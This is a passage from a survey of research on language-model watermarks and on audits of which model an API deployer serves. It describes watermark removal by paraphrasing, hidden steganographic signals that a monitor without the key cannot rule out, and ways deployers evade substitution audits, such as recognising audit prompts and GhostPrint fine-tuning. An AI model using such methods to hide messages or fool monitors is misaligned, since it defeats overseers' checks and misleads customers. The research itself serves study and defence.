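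The automated judges were also unreliable. Human annotators compared 795 altered texts with their originals, and the best judge, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, predicted their verdicts with an F1 of 77.4%. Over a long walk, such errors let bad changes accumulate or block good ones. GPT-4o was too expensive to use at every step, so the attacks used a weaker judge with an F1 of 69.8%.

Harel-Canada and colleagues counted a watermark as removed if the text's score fell within the range of about 98% of unmarked texts. By this standard, the attacks succeeded 26.1% of the time on average. People then compared a sample of the successes with the originals, up to 20 for each combination of watermark and attack, and judged about 60% of them worse. Correcting for this lowered the success rate to 10.5%.

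This average includes several methods that almost never worked, and an attacker who had tried them would avoid them. The table shows the best method for each watermark, including Adaptive, which marks only positions where the model has many plausible choices.

| Watermark | Best method | Removed | Removed, with quality preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIR | Rewriting one sentence at a time | 75% | 49% |
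| Green list | Replacing six tokens at a time | 32% | 23% |
| Adaptive | Rewriting the whole document | 45% | 18% |

The human review covered only 20 texts for each of these rows, so the last column is imprecise. The standard was also demanding, because an altered text could lose by chance when annotators picked a favourite between two equally good texts instead of calling them equal.

The theorem describes what happens if the walk mixes and the judge is accurate. These experiments show that the available tools met neither condition, so they don't refute the theorem. Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that better tools could always meet both conditions, because acceptable texts may fall into separate groups with no acceptable texts between them. For example, two good short stories can have entirely different plots, and a half-finished blend of them would probably be incoherent. An attacker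 who makes small changes and insists on quality at every step could not get from one to the other.

But removing a watermark doesn't require the walk to mix. The test of origins detects any trace of the starting text, including its plot, argument and names, whereas most watermark detectors check only the choice of tokens. A good paraphrase keeps the content, so it is easy to trace to its original, but it may still have lost the watermark. An attacker can usually remove the watermark without leaving the island, since most wordings of one story would not trigger the detector.

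Paraphrasing experiments confirm this. Bias inversion and plain rewriting by a language model both removed most watermarks at acceptable quality, without a random walk. Both results rely on quality ratings by language models, which Harel-Canada and colleagues found to be unreliable, but Sadasivan and colleagues also collected ratings from people. When they paraphrased watermarked texts repeatedly, detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from 99.3% to as low as 9.7%. People rated 89% of a sample of these paraphrases as good or excellent in grammar and text quality, and 70% as nearly or fully equivalent in content.

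The random-walk theorem matters most for watermarks that paraphrasing might not remove. If the key influenced the plot of a story or the choice of arguments in an essay, an attacker who kept that content would keep the watermark. Harel-Canada and colleagues' results suggest that a walk of small edits would rarely replace such content, but a sufficiently capable model could replace it in one step by writing a new text. They exclude this case because an attacker with an equally good unmarked model doesn't need the marked text. As freely available models improve, more attackers will have such a model.

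### Watermarks that no efficient test can find

Detection is much more limited without the key. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2024) call a watermark undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the marked model from the original, even if the algorithm can send as many prompts as it has time for and choose each one after seeing the earlier answers.

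A distortion-free watermark gives a weaker guarantee, because it preserves only the distribution of a single response. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) shows that many existing watermarks can be detected from several responses. One well-known distortion-free scheme takes its random numbers from a fixed list, which it reads in a loop from a random starting point. If the list has 256 entries, the model can give at most 256 different answers to any prompt. Someone who sends the same prompt 1,000 times will see many exact repetitions, which would be very unlikely for long answers from an unwatermarked model.

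Christ and colleagues avoid such repetitions by making the random numbers depend on a long, unpredictable piece of the response itself. The software works in three steps:

1. It writes the opening of the response with ordinary random numbers.
2. Once the opening contains so much entropy that the model will almost certainly never write it again, the software combines it with the secret key to compute the remaining random numbers.
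3. It uses these numbers to sample the rest of the response in the usual way.

The detector has no record of where the opening ends, so it tries each possible position, recomputes the numbers with the key and checks whether the following words match them.

Step 2 uses a pseudorandom function. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish this function's outputs from true random numbers. With true random numbers, the software would be running the original model. Anyone who could efficiently distinguish the marked model from the original could therefore also distinguish the function's outputs from random numbers, which the cryptographic assumption rules out.

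This construction is fragile because if someone changes one word of the opening, the detector computes entirely different numbers and finds nothing. Pseudorandom codes, which Christ and Gunn introduced in 2024, are meant to fix this. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy so that a reader can recover a message despite some errors. Writing every bit three times is a simple example, but anyone would notice the pattern. In a pseudorandom code, only someone with the key can see the redundancy, and the bits look random to everyone else. The software uses these bits in place of random ones to choose tokens, and the detector can still recognise the code after someone changes some of the words.

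Wang and Shang do not consider any existing undetectable watermark practical. Christ and Gunn's analysis treats errors as independent random bit flips, which is unrealistic for a language model. A later scheme also tolerates insertions and deletions, but its proof requires the vocabulary to grow with the level of security, and a real model's vocabulary is fixed. Wang and Shang's own undetectable scheme is also only theoretical, and their separate practical scheme is not guaranteed to be undetectable.

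An undetectable watermark prevents people without the key from finding the signal or learning its rules from samples, but it may still be easy to remove. Paraphrasing replaces its tokens like any others, and the random-walk theorem also applies to it.

### What a monitor without the key can't rule out

A monitor without the key can't rule out a hidden signal in a model's output. The output might match that of a trusted reference model in every test that anyone without the key could run, and still carry information that someone with the key can read. Zhang and colleagues note that watermarking is a special case of steganography, the practice of hiding information in other data. A deployer could use the same technique to record which customer received a text, or to pass a message to another program that has the key.

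This is compatible with Chakraborty and colleagues' conclusion that enough samples will reveal any difference, because they consider the best conceivable detector, regardless of how much computing it needs. For any particular key, the TV between large batches of output from the marked and original models is close to 1, because the detector with that key can tell them apart. A detector with unlimited computing could try every key. But with a 128-bit key, a computer that checked a trillion keys per second would need about 10 billion billion years, and collecting more samples doesn't help someone who can't do this search.

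Sadasivan and colleagues define a computational version of TV, which considers only tests that an efficient algorithm can carry out, to answer an objection to their theorem. The objection is that language models use pseudorandom numbers, so in principle their outputs differ greatly from human text. However, no efficient detector can exploit this difference without the random number generator's seed. For an undetectable watermark, the computational TV between marked and original output is practically zero, although the ordinary TV is not.

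A hidden signal of this kind can't noticeably change the model's behaviour. If it made the model recommend a certain product more often or give worse answers, a tester could detect it by counting the recommendations or grading the answers. An unkeyed monitor can therefore detect changes in what a model says on the prompts it tests, but it can't rule out a hidden signal in the choice between equally likely wordings.

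Planting such a signal also requires enough entropy in the output, and Wang and Shang note that this is true of every watermark that works by choosing tokens. If the opening in Christ and colleagues' scheme needs 128 bits of entropy and each token supplies one bit on average, the first 128 tokens carry no signal. A short or forced answer, such as "yes" or a name, can't carry a signal under this scheme.

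The guarantee also depends on cryptographic assumptions. Christ and colleagues assume only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. This assumption is standard in cryptography but unproven. Wang and Shang's theoretical scheme relies on a more specific assumption, that it is hard to find a hidden rule from examples when some of the answers are wrong. An efficient algorithm for finding such rules would remove the guarantee.

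Real watermarks may be hidden much less well than theory allows. Desyatirikov's fruit test found a probable trace of Claude's watermark without the key. A positive result from such a test is evidence of a signal, but a negative one could mean either that there is no signal or that the deployer hid it better.

Finally, whoever plants the signal must control the random numbers used for sampling, as the deployer does. To send a similar signal on its own, a model would need precise control over the probabilities it computes. An outside party that supplied the random numbers and could repeat the computation with the same model would notice any token the deployer had chosen differently. Customers of a commercial service usually can't make this check because they see only the finished text.

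## How do outsiders test which model a deployer is serving?

People who use a language model over the internet pay for a named model and receive only text. The deployer could serve a cheaper or altered model under the same name, which researchers call model substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists several likely substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, an unrelated model, a fine-tuned variant or a quantized copy. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 16, so the model needs less memory and costs less to run.

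Substituting a cheaper model for the advertised one can save a lot of money. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists September 2026 prices for a million tokens of output as $10 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and $0.50 for its GPT-6 Luna. A reseller that charges for Sol but sends one request in ten to Luna would cut its output costs by about 9.5%, and a customer could hardly notice this from any single answer. Cai and colleagues point out that a deployer may also redirect requests when the advertised version is overloaded, so the motive isn't always dishonest.

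### Comparing two sets of completions

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare text from the deployer's service with text from a trusted copy of the model. Their test works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses 20 to 25 prompts, such as fragments of Wikipedia articles to continue, and collects about ten completions per prompt from each source.
2. For every pair of completions of the same prompt, software counts the positions at which both texts have the same token or character.
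3. It averages these counts separately for pairs within each sample and for pairs that mix the two samples.
4. It adds the two within-sample averages and subtracts twice the mixed average. The result estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance that is zero when both sources have the same distribution.
5. To get a p-value, it shuffles the completions between the two samples many times and finds how often a shuffle gives a distance at least as large as the real one.

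If completions from the same source agree in 20 positions on average and completions from different sources agree in 18, the distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 18 = 4. The shuffles show whether chance alone often produces a distance that large.

In simulations with five open models, the test had a median power of 77% against quantized and watermarked versions, at a false positive rate of 5%. The watermark was the green-list scheme, so a deployer serving the right model could fail the test because it added a watermark.

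In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints run by nine companies, with each endpoint offering one of four Llama models. An honest company might run the weights at 32-bit or 16-bit precision, so an endpoint failed only if its outputs differed from those of both versions. The test therefore used a small composite null, meaning that its definition of "honest" covered more than one configuration. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four from Perplexity and three of Amazon's four. Each audit cost less than $1. Gao's co-author Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, which was one of the companies tested and passed on all four of its endpoints.

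These failures show that the output differed from the reference, but not why. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B produced less varied text than the reference model. Given the start of a book citation, it gave the same publisher and year in all three samples that Gao and colleagues print. A lower temperature than the auditors requested could have caused this without any change of model. Perplexity's endpoint was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but even a difference that large doesn't show that Perplexity served a different model.

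### Identity checks on resellers

Resellers arouse more suspicion of fraud. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to proprietary models in regions where the developers don't offer them. They found 17 such services used across 187 academic papers. In late 2025, they tested eight models at each of three services, 24 endpoints in all, with LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of queries and looks for the known model with the most similar answers.

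Eleven endpoints (45.8%) matched a model other than the one advertised. One reseller charged 9% more than OpenAI's price for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers looked like those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

Zhang and colleagues also ran LLMmap on six endpoints they set up themselves. It wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. At the 3% rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average, so false alarms can't explain all eleven failures.

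Some of the individual matches are doubtful, however. Two endpoints matched a larger model than the one advertised (GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini), which would normally cost the reseller more. At two resellers, the endpoints advertised as GPT-5 matched a GLM model with 9 billion parameters. But they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, where a model that small should do far worse.

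A reseller's model can pass a fingerprint test and still perform worse than it does through the official provider. LLMmap recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but there the model answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced the model's thinking budget to save money. They stress that neither a mismatch nor poor performance proves what a reseller intended.

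China's Ministry of State Security also warned on 8 June 2026 that some resellers pass off low-end models as high-end ones, as 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek) reported in *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026). Low prices alone are weak evidence of this, because some resellers undercut the developers in other ways, which according to the magazine include sharing one subscription among dozens of customers, reselling free trial credits and selling their customers' data.

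### One answer per prompt

Model Equality Testing sends each prompt several times, which a deployer could notice. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one answer per prompt, so the auditor's queries can look like ordinary traffic:

1. The auditor sends 100 different user questions to the service, once each.
2. For each question, the auditor also generates 100 answers with a trusted local copy of the model.
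3. The local copy scores all the answers. A token has rank 1 if the copy considered it the most likely next token, rank 2 if it was the second most likely, and so on. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its ranks.
4. The auditor records what share of the local answers score below the service's answer, breaking ties at random.
5. If the service runs the same model, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the 100 questions. A standard test, the Cramér–von Mises test, measures how far they depart from an even spread.

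Zhu and colleagues mixed answers from a substitute into those of the real model and averaged their test's power over all proportions from 0% to 100%. For a 4-bit copy of Gemma-2-9B, their test averaged 39%, compared with 21% for the MMD test. For an 8-bit copy, both tests averaged 4% to 5%, no better than their false positive rate. Quantization to 8 bits changes this model's output very little, so customers may not notice it either.

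The rank-based test is also less sensitive to formatting. One service that offered Mistral 7B left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. Texts that should have matched no longer lined up, and the MMD test flagged the endpoint every time. The rank-based test flagged it in only 19% of trials. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test's rate fell to 21%.

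An auditor can't run a local copy of a proprietary model, but can buy reference answers from its developer. Miao and colleagues send the deployer five questions, 50 times each. Every question has a fixed set of possible answers, such as a choice of number. They compare how often each answer appears with its frequency in 1,000 stored reference answers per question. An audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048. For the four advertised models they examined most closely, each with 15 possible substitutes, the verdict was correct more than 99.5% of the time.

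These results apply when the reseller uses the same settings as the reference. If the settings differ, the test can reject the right model, and the test alone can't determine the cause. A stored reference may also go out of date if the developer adds a watermark, as probably happened with Claude Sonnet 5 between Desyatirikov's two rounds of the fruit test.

### Tracking an endpoint over time

Another approach is to compare a service with its own past. Some services return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely next tokens, which Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Every hour, their software sends the prompt "x" and requests a single token with these values.

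The values fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, partly because servers process requests in batches. The software therefore averages each token's value over 24 hourly queries and compares the result with the average over the next 24. It reports a change if the mean difference across tokens is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

In laboratory tests, this type of comparison could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Running it every hour costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints from 10 companies over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights.

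No company confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. One of the 37 changes was probably cosmetic, because the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. Tracking can't detect an endpoint that has served the wrong model from the start. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned log probabilities.

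*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect model changes from text alone. The method uses prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. Near temperature 0, even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so a first token that used to alternate between the two becomes constant. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

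A model's responses can also change without the deployer intending it. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded some of Claude's responses and went unnoticed for weeks. At the peak, they affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests.

### Testing against many honest configurations

Honest deployers serve the same model in many ways. They choose a temperature, exclude unlikely tokens or penalize repetition. Some add a system prompt, instructions that the model reads before the user's message. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a composite null hypothesis that covers 16 to 19 such configurations, compared with two in Gao and colleagues' audit.

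API-TAIL distinguishes honest changes in settings from partial substitution of another model. A different temperature makes all of a service's responses somewhat more or less predictable. Substituting another model for 10% of requests leaves most responses unchanged but adds a few that are very unusual for the advertised model. The test adjusts for the general shift and then counts the unusual responses. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights, so the test works only for open models.

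The auditor sends 200 different prompts and scores each response with a local copy of the model. A token's surprisal is s = −ln p, where p is the probability that the copy gives it. The copy also computes the average surprisal H that it would expect at that position, which is the entropy, and the variance σ² of the surprisal. The score of the whole response is its excess surprisal in standard deviations:

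z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

Suppose a response has 30 tokens, and at each position the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. A typical response has the less likely token at three positions and scores 0. A response that has it at eight positions scores about 3.0. The model itself produces eight or more in about one of every 130 responses, so a few scores this high among 200 responses are not suspicious.

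All these quantities depend on the temperature. If the deployer samples at 1.0 and the auditor assumes 0.5, almost every response looks too surprising. The auditor therefore tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the 200 scores closest to zero. This "effective temperature" may differ from the deployer's actual setting because it also absorbs part of the effect of penalties and system prompts.

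The auditor then counts the responses that still score above 3. To set a threshold for this count, the auditor runs the advertised model locally under each honest configuration, simulates many audits and finds the count that 95% of them don't exceed. The threshold is the highest of these counts. An audit costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

Mei and colleagues tested two models that many companies offer through OpenRouter, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. They collected short responses of up to 30 tokens at a temperature of 0.5, and long responses of up to 400 tokens at each company's default settings. They measured false alarm rates on 26 endpoints that they classed as honest.

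| Advertised model | Responses | Honest endpoints | Flagged if unusual responses exceed | Highest false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Short | 17 | 7 of 200 | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Long | 17 | 5 of 200 | 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Short | 9 | 8 of 200 | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Long | 9 | 5 of 200 | 6.9% |

Most endpoints classified as honest had false alarm rates well below 1%. But that classification relied on the companies' own documentation and a short check that the endpoints obeyed the temperature setting. If a company secretly substituted a model the test can't detect, its endpoint would still count as honest, with a low false alarm rate.

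To measure power, Mei and colleagues mixed real responses from substitute models with responses they generated from the advertised model. The next table gives the power with 200 requests when the substitute answers 5%, 10% or 25% of them.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Short responses (5%, 10%, 25%) | Long responses (5%, 10%, 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76%, 100%, 100% | 94%, 100%, 100% |
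| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 29%, 83%, 100% | 69%, 99%, 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23%, 73%, 98% | 74%, 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another company | 9%, 33%, 73% | 19%, 69%, 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 11%, 42%, 78% | 0%, 0%, 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 56%, 100%, 100% | 96%, 100%, 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 54%, 99%, 100% | 96%, 100%, 100% |
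| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 29%, 89%, 100% | 95%, 100%, 100% |

The thresholds explain much of this pattern. For short Qwen responses, the test detects a substitution only if at least eight of the 200 responses score above 3. At a substitution rate of 10%, about 20 responses come from the substitute, so the test usually succeeds if half of them score above 3. At 5%, only about ten come from the substitute, so most of them would have to score that high.

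Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model, is the hardest substitute to detect. Increasing the number of requests from 200 to 400 raises the power at a 10% rate from 33% to 62% for short responses from the other company, and from 69% to 93% for long ones. This substitute has as many parameters as the advertised model, so a deployer would probably save less with it than with one of the smaller models.

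### The cost of allowing for honest variation

The false alarm rates hold only for configurations similar to those in the composite null. Mei and colleagues excluded one Qwen endpoint from the 26 because, according to its documentation, it adds its own system prompt. API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones, even though the composite null includes a default system prompt. *AgentProv* (2026) also reports that deployers' system prompts cause text-based tests to flag honest companies.

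Leaving penalties out of the composite null can also raise the false alarm rate. When Mei and colleagues removed the five penalty configurations, the highest rate for short Qwen responses rose from 3.5% to 26.9%. The endpoint with the 26.9% rate belonged to the model's developer, which presumably serves its own model honestly.

In other cases, whether an alarm is false depends on what the customer means by the advertised model. API-TAIL flagged five Gemma endpoints with 4-bit weights in 2% to 53% of audits with long responses. A customer who accepts quantization would consider these alarms false, but one who expects the original weights might welcome them.

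An auditor can prevent false alarms by adding configurations to the composite null, the set of configurations accepted as honest, but this may make substitution harder to detect. The threshold is the highest count that any configuration in the set requires, so adding one can raise the threshold but never lower it.

Mei and colleagues adapted two older tests, Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test, to the same composite null and tried them on short responses with 200 requests. Both had zero power at a 10% substitution rate. In a separate check on Qwen, Model Equality Testing was given ten responses per prompt, as in its original design, and still had zero power against two substitute models at rates up to 25%.

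Both older tests measure any difference between two distributions, and a legitimate change of temperature can make a bigger difference than a substitute model that answers one request in ten. A threshold high enough to tolerate the temperature change therefore also lets the substitute pass. API-TAIL has the same problem without its temperature adjustment, and its power then falls to zero in three of the four combinations of model and response length. The comparison may favour API-TAIL because its developers chose the configurations and adapted the competing tests. The comparison doesn't contradict the older tests' published results, which come from comparisons with only one or two known configurations.

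The temperature adjustment doesn't solve every case. In long responses, API-TAIL detected Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute answered a quarter of 400 requests. When another company served the same release, API-TAIL detected it 98% of the time at the same substitution rate, with only 200 requests. For short responses, where the auditors fixed the sampling settings, the two versions were about equally easy to detect. The developer's default settings are therefore the most likely explanation, although Mei and colleagues didn't identify which settings made the substitute's responses look typical of the newer model.

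## How can a deployer game those tests?

The results so far mostly concern deployers that don't react to being audited. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, distinguishes three kinds of dishonest deployer. The first substitutes a cheaper model for the advertised one and ignores audits. The second recognises audit prompts and sends them to the advertised model. The third tries to make the cheaper model imitate the advertised one.

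### Deployers that ignore audits

Bruckner's own test asks for one-word answers to trivial requests, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and each favours particular answers. In 30 samples, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53. A model's fingerprint consists of its answer frequencies for ten such requests in four languages. Bruckner collected fingerprints of 165 models through OpenRouter for about $34.

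An auditor compares an endpoint's answer frequencies with those of a trusted reference, using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The median distance was 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between different models. At the threshold where the test rejected honest endpoints as often as it accepted substitutes, both error rates were 7.3%. With only eight of the 40 prompts, or about 120 queries, both rates rose to 10.6%.

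An error rate of 7.3% is low enough for screening but too high to justify an accusation. If 5 endpoints in 100 served the wrong model, the test would catch four or five of them and also flag about seven honest ones. The true rate may be higher, because the "honest" comparisons were between two halves of a single collection of answers. When two companies served nominally the same model, the median distance was 0.23. Ten of 34 such pairs were farther apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the cause was substitution or a difference in settings.

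Even a deployer that ignores audits can escape detection by using a substitute model for only some requests. If the substitute answers a fraction ε of them, each answer's frequency moves only that fraction of the way from the real model's value to the substitute's. Tests such as Model Equality Testing measure a squared distance, which is proportional to ε². At ε = 10%, the squared distance is 1% of what it would be if the substitute answered every request, and the auditor needs about 100 times as many queries. Surrounding a watermarked passage with a long human text weakens the watermark's signal in the same way.

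*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, an audit that instead counts individual answers the real model rarely gives. If the substitute gives such answers often enough, the number of queries needed grows only with 1/ε. On average, IRIS detected 30% substitution 85% of the time at a false positive rate of 1.7%, but this average covers only pairs of models that its prompts could separate well.

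### Deployers that recognise audits

A deployer sees every request, so it can send suspected audit prompts to the real model and everything else to the substitute. Bruckner expects this to be difficult, because an auditor can reword a request for a random colour in endless ways. But he didn't test rewordings, or any deployer that reacts to the audit.

Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, trained a simple text classifier to recognise 407 audit prompts, including paraphrases. At a false positive rate of 1% on real user requests, it recognised 98% of them. Embedding the prompts in natural requests lowered this to 46%. When the training data contained no requests for random values, the classifier recognised only 4% of such requests, but adding a single example fixed this. A new kind of audit prompt may therefore go undetected only until its inventor publishes it.

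A deployer loses very little when it mistakes an ordinary request for an audit. If it does this with 1% of ordinary requests, it answers those with the model it advertised and keeps 99% of its savings. It can therefore act on much weaker suspicions than an auditor, who risks accusing an innocent company.

Recognising audit queries helps a deployer against some audits more than others. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, had a small neural network memorise past audit queries and send similar ones to the real model. Against LLMmap, which uses a fixed set of unusual queries, this raised the rate at which a small Qwen2 model passed as a larger one from 4% to 70%. The same method made no difference against a classifier that examines answers to ordinary chat questions.

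API-TAIL's figures can illustrate how much detection power an auditor loses when a deployer recognises some of the audit prompts. Suppose a deployer advertises Qwen3.8-27B but answers 25% of requests with the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, as served by another company. If the deployer recognises 60% of the audit prompts and answers those with the advertised model, the substitute answers 25% × 40% = 10% of the audit. If it recognises 80%, the share falls to 5%. The table uses the measured power for long responses at each of these rates.

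| Audit prompts recognised | Substitution in the audit | Power with 200 requests | Power with 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 98% | 100% |
| 60% | 10% | 69% | 93% |
| 80% | 5% | 19% | 30% |

Other customers still get the substitute for about a quarter of their requests in all three cases. Doubling the number of requests mostly makes up for 60% recognition but not for 80%. If the deployer recognised every test prompt, more requests wouldn't help, because all the answers would come from the real model. These figures are only an illustration, because *API-TAIL* didn't test recognition and its prompts are ordinary chat, code and maths questions, which may be hard to recognise.

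Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, simulated a deployer who recognises only some of the test prompts in an audit of coding agents (models that read, edit and run code). The audit combines these prompts with coding tasks. It normally detected a copy of Qwen3.5-27B with 4-bit weights every time, but its detection rate fell to 15% when the real model answered half of the test prompts. It could still detect more distinctive substitutes from the coding tasks. Those tasks can sometimes be recognised too. After seeing ten leaked audits, a classifier recognised at least 99.6% of the audits built from artificial tasks, but almost none of those built from real software issues.

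The closest watermark counterpart is Desyatirikov's modified version of SynthID-Text, which marked ordinary writing but not the position that an established test examined. In both cases, the test gives a correct result for text that doesn't represent the rest of the output.

A deployer can also avoid audits without recognising any prompt. Most audits start a new conversation for every query, so a deployer could answer the first few turns of each conversation with the real model and the rest with a substitute. Later turns cost more because each one resends the whole conversation. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, switching after the fourth turn cut the bill by 52% to 61%.

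The handoff also makes the substitute harder to detect, because a model tends to continue in the style of the conversation so far. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over from Claude Sonnet 5.5, a classifier detected the substitution in 54% of replies, compared with 87% when Haiku had written the whole conversation.

### Deployers that imitate the claimed model

Bruckner argues that full imitation would leave a deployer little to gain from substituting one model for another, because matching a model's answer frequencies on arbitrary prompts would practically require running that model.

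But an audit doesn't use arbitrary prompts. For Bruckner's own test, a deployer could store 40 tables of answer frequencies, work out which table a prompt belongs to and draw an answer from it at random. This would take almost no compute, and the answer frequencies would match the real model's as closely as the deployer had measured them. His argument therefore holds only if the deployer can't predict what kind of prompt the auditor will use.

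Zhang, Li and Wang's attack, GhostPrint, exploits this gap. It assumes that the deployer knows what kind of queries the auditor sends and how the audit judges the answers, but not the exact queries. The attack has three steps:

1. The deployer collects a strong model's answers to queries of the same kind.
2. It fine-tunes a weak model to reproduce these answers and the strong model's next-token probabilities. To save money, it trains only a small correction to the weak model's weights.
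3. It builds its own copy of the audit, has the weak model write several answers to each query, and trains it further on the ones that look most like the strong model's.

Zhang and colleagues first prove a limit on such imitation by comparing one weight matrix from each model. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions in its output. Suppose the strong model's matrix has rank 100, the weak model's has rank 60 and the correction has rank 16. The strong matrix and the corrected weak matrix must then differ in at least 100 − 60 − 16 = 24 directions, so some inputs will always give different results.

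Their two theorems explain why an audit may miss this difference. The first is about narrow query sets. A deployer can aim a rank-16 correction at the 16 directions in which the auditor's queries vary most, and the remaining average error is limited by how much the queries vary in all other directions. If the top 16 directions account for 99% of the variation, little error remains.

The second theorem is about weak classifiers. A classifier whose weight matrix has rank at most 16 reduces every answer to at most 16 independent quantities. A rank-16 correction can make the two models agree exactly on all of these quantities for every query.

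All three results describe a single matrix, while a language model has hundreds with nonlinear steps between them. Two models with different matrices could also write the same text. The lower bound therefore doesn't prove Bruckner's claim, and the theorems don't guarantee that an attack will succeed.

The experiments substituted small models for larger ones from the same family and tested them with three audits. Two were LLMmap and Model Equality Testing, from the previous section. The third was a classifier trained to tell the two models apart by their answers to chat questions. The table shows how often each audit accepted the small model as the large one, before and after the attack.

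| Small model posing as large | LLMmap | Chat classifier | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1, 2B as 7B | 12% → 95% | 7% → 59% | 7% → 23% |
| Qwen2, 1.5B as 7B | 4% → 76% | 7% → 71% | 33% → 40% |
| Phi-3, 3.8B as 14B | 6% → 80% | 29% → 64% | 43% → 60% |
| The real large models | 81–92% | 77–99% | 97–100% |

As the first theorem would suggest, the attack worked best against LLMmap, which has the narrowest set of queries. It helped least against Model Equality Testing. That audit seems to have been weak in this experiment, since it accepted two of the three small models at least a third of the time before any attack.

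The fine-tuning changed the small models' scores on three standard benchmarks by at most 2.4 percentage points, so they still had the abilities of small models. The disguised Gemma solved 9% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 50% for the model it imitated, so a simple maths test would have exposed it. The gap was much smaller for the disguised Phi-3, which solved 78%, compared with 86% for the model it imitated.

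Imitating a model from another family gave mixed results. Gemma 2B imitating Qwen2-7B fooled the chat classifier 95% of the time but never fooled LLMmap, and Qwen2-1.5B imitating Gemma 7B fooled LLMmap only 6% of the time. LLMmap picks one model out of 52, whereas the chat classifier chooses between two, which may explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues tested no target model with more than 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the attack would work for the models resellers most often advertise.

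GhostPrint resembles the watermark forgery attacks that train a model on marked text, except that the deployer has to copy whichever patterns in the text the auditor measures instead of a signal that someone planted.

Paraphrasing is much less useful here than against watermarks, because the new wording has to resemble one particular model's. When Zhang and colleagues paraphrased the small models' answers instead of fine-tuning the models, the success rate against LLMmap was 20% for Gemma, 40% for Qwen2 and 0% for Phi-3.

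Choosing among several drafts helps the deployer somewhat more. Tian tested a deployer that knows how the auditor scores replies, generates eight drafts with the substitute and returns the one that scores best. This lowered the detection rate from 90% to 78%. It helped little when the auditor scored replies differently, and it made the substitute's output eight times as expensive.

### Auditing tool choices instead of text

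Many commercial models now work as agents that call tools, such as functions for sending an email or creating a calendar entry. *AgentProv* identifies a model by the tools it chooses. In each of 20 tasks, the auditor makes a neutral request and offers several tools that would work equally well, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo for an email. The tool descriptions have similar lengths, and the order of the tools changes at random.

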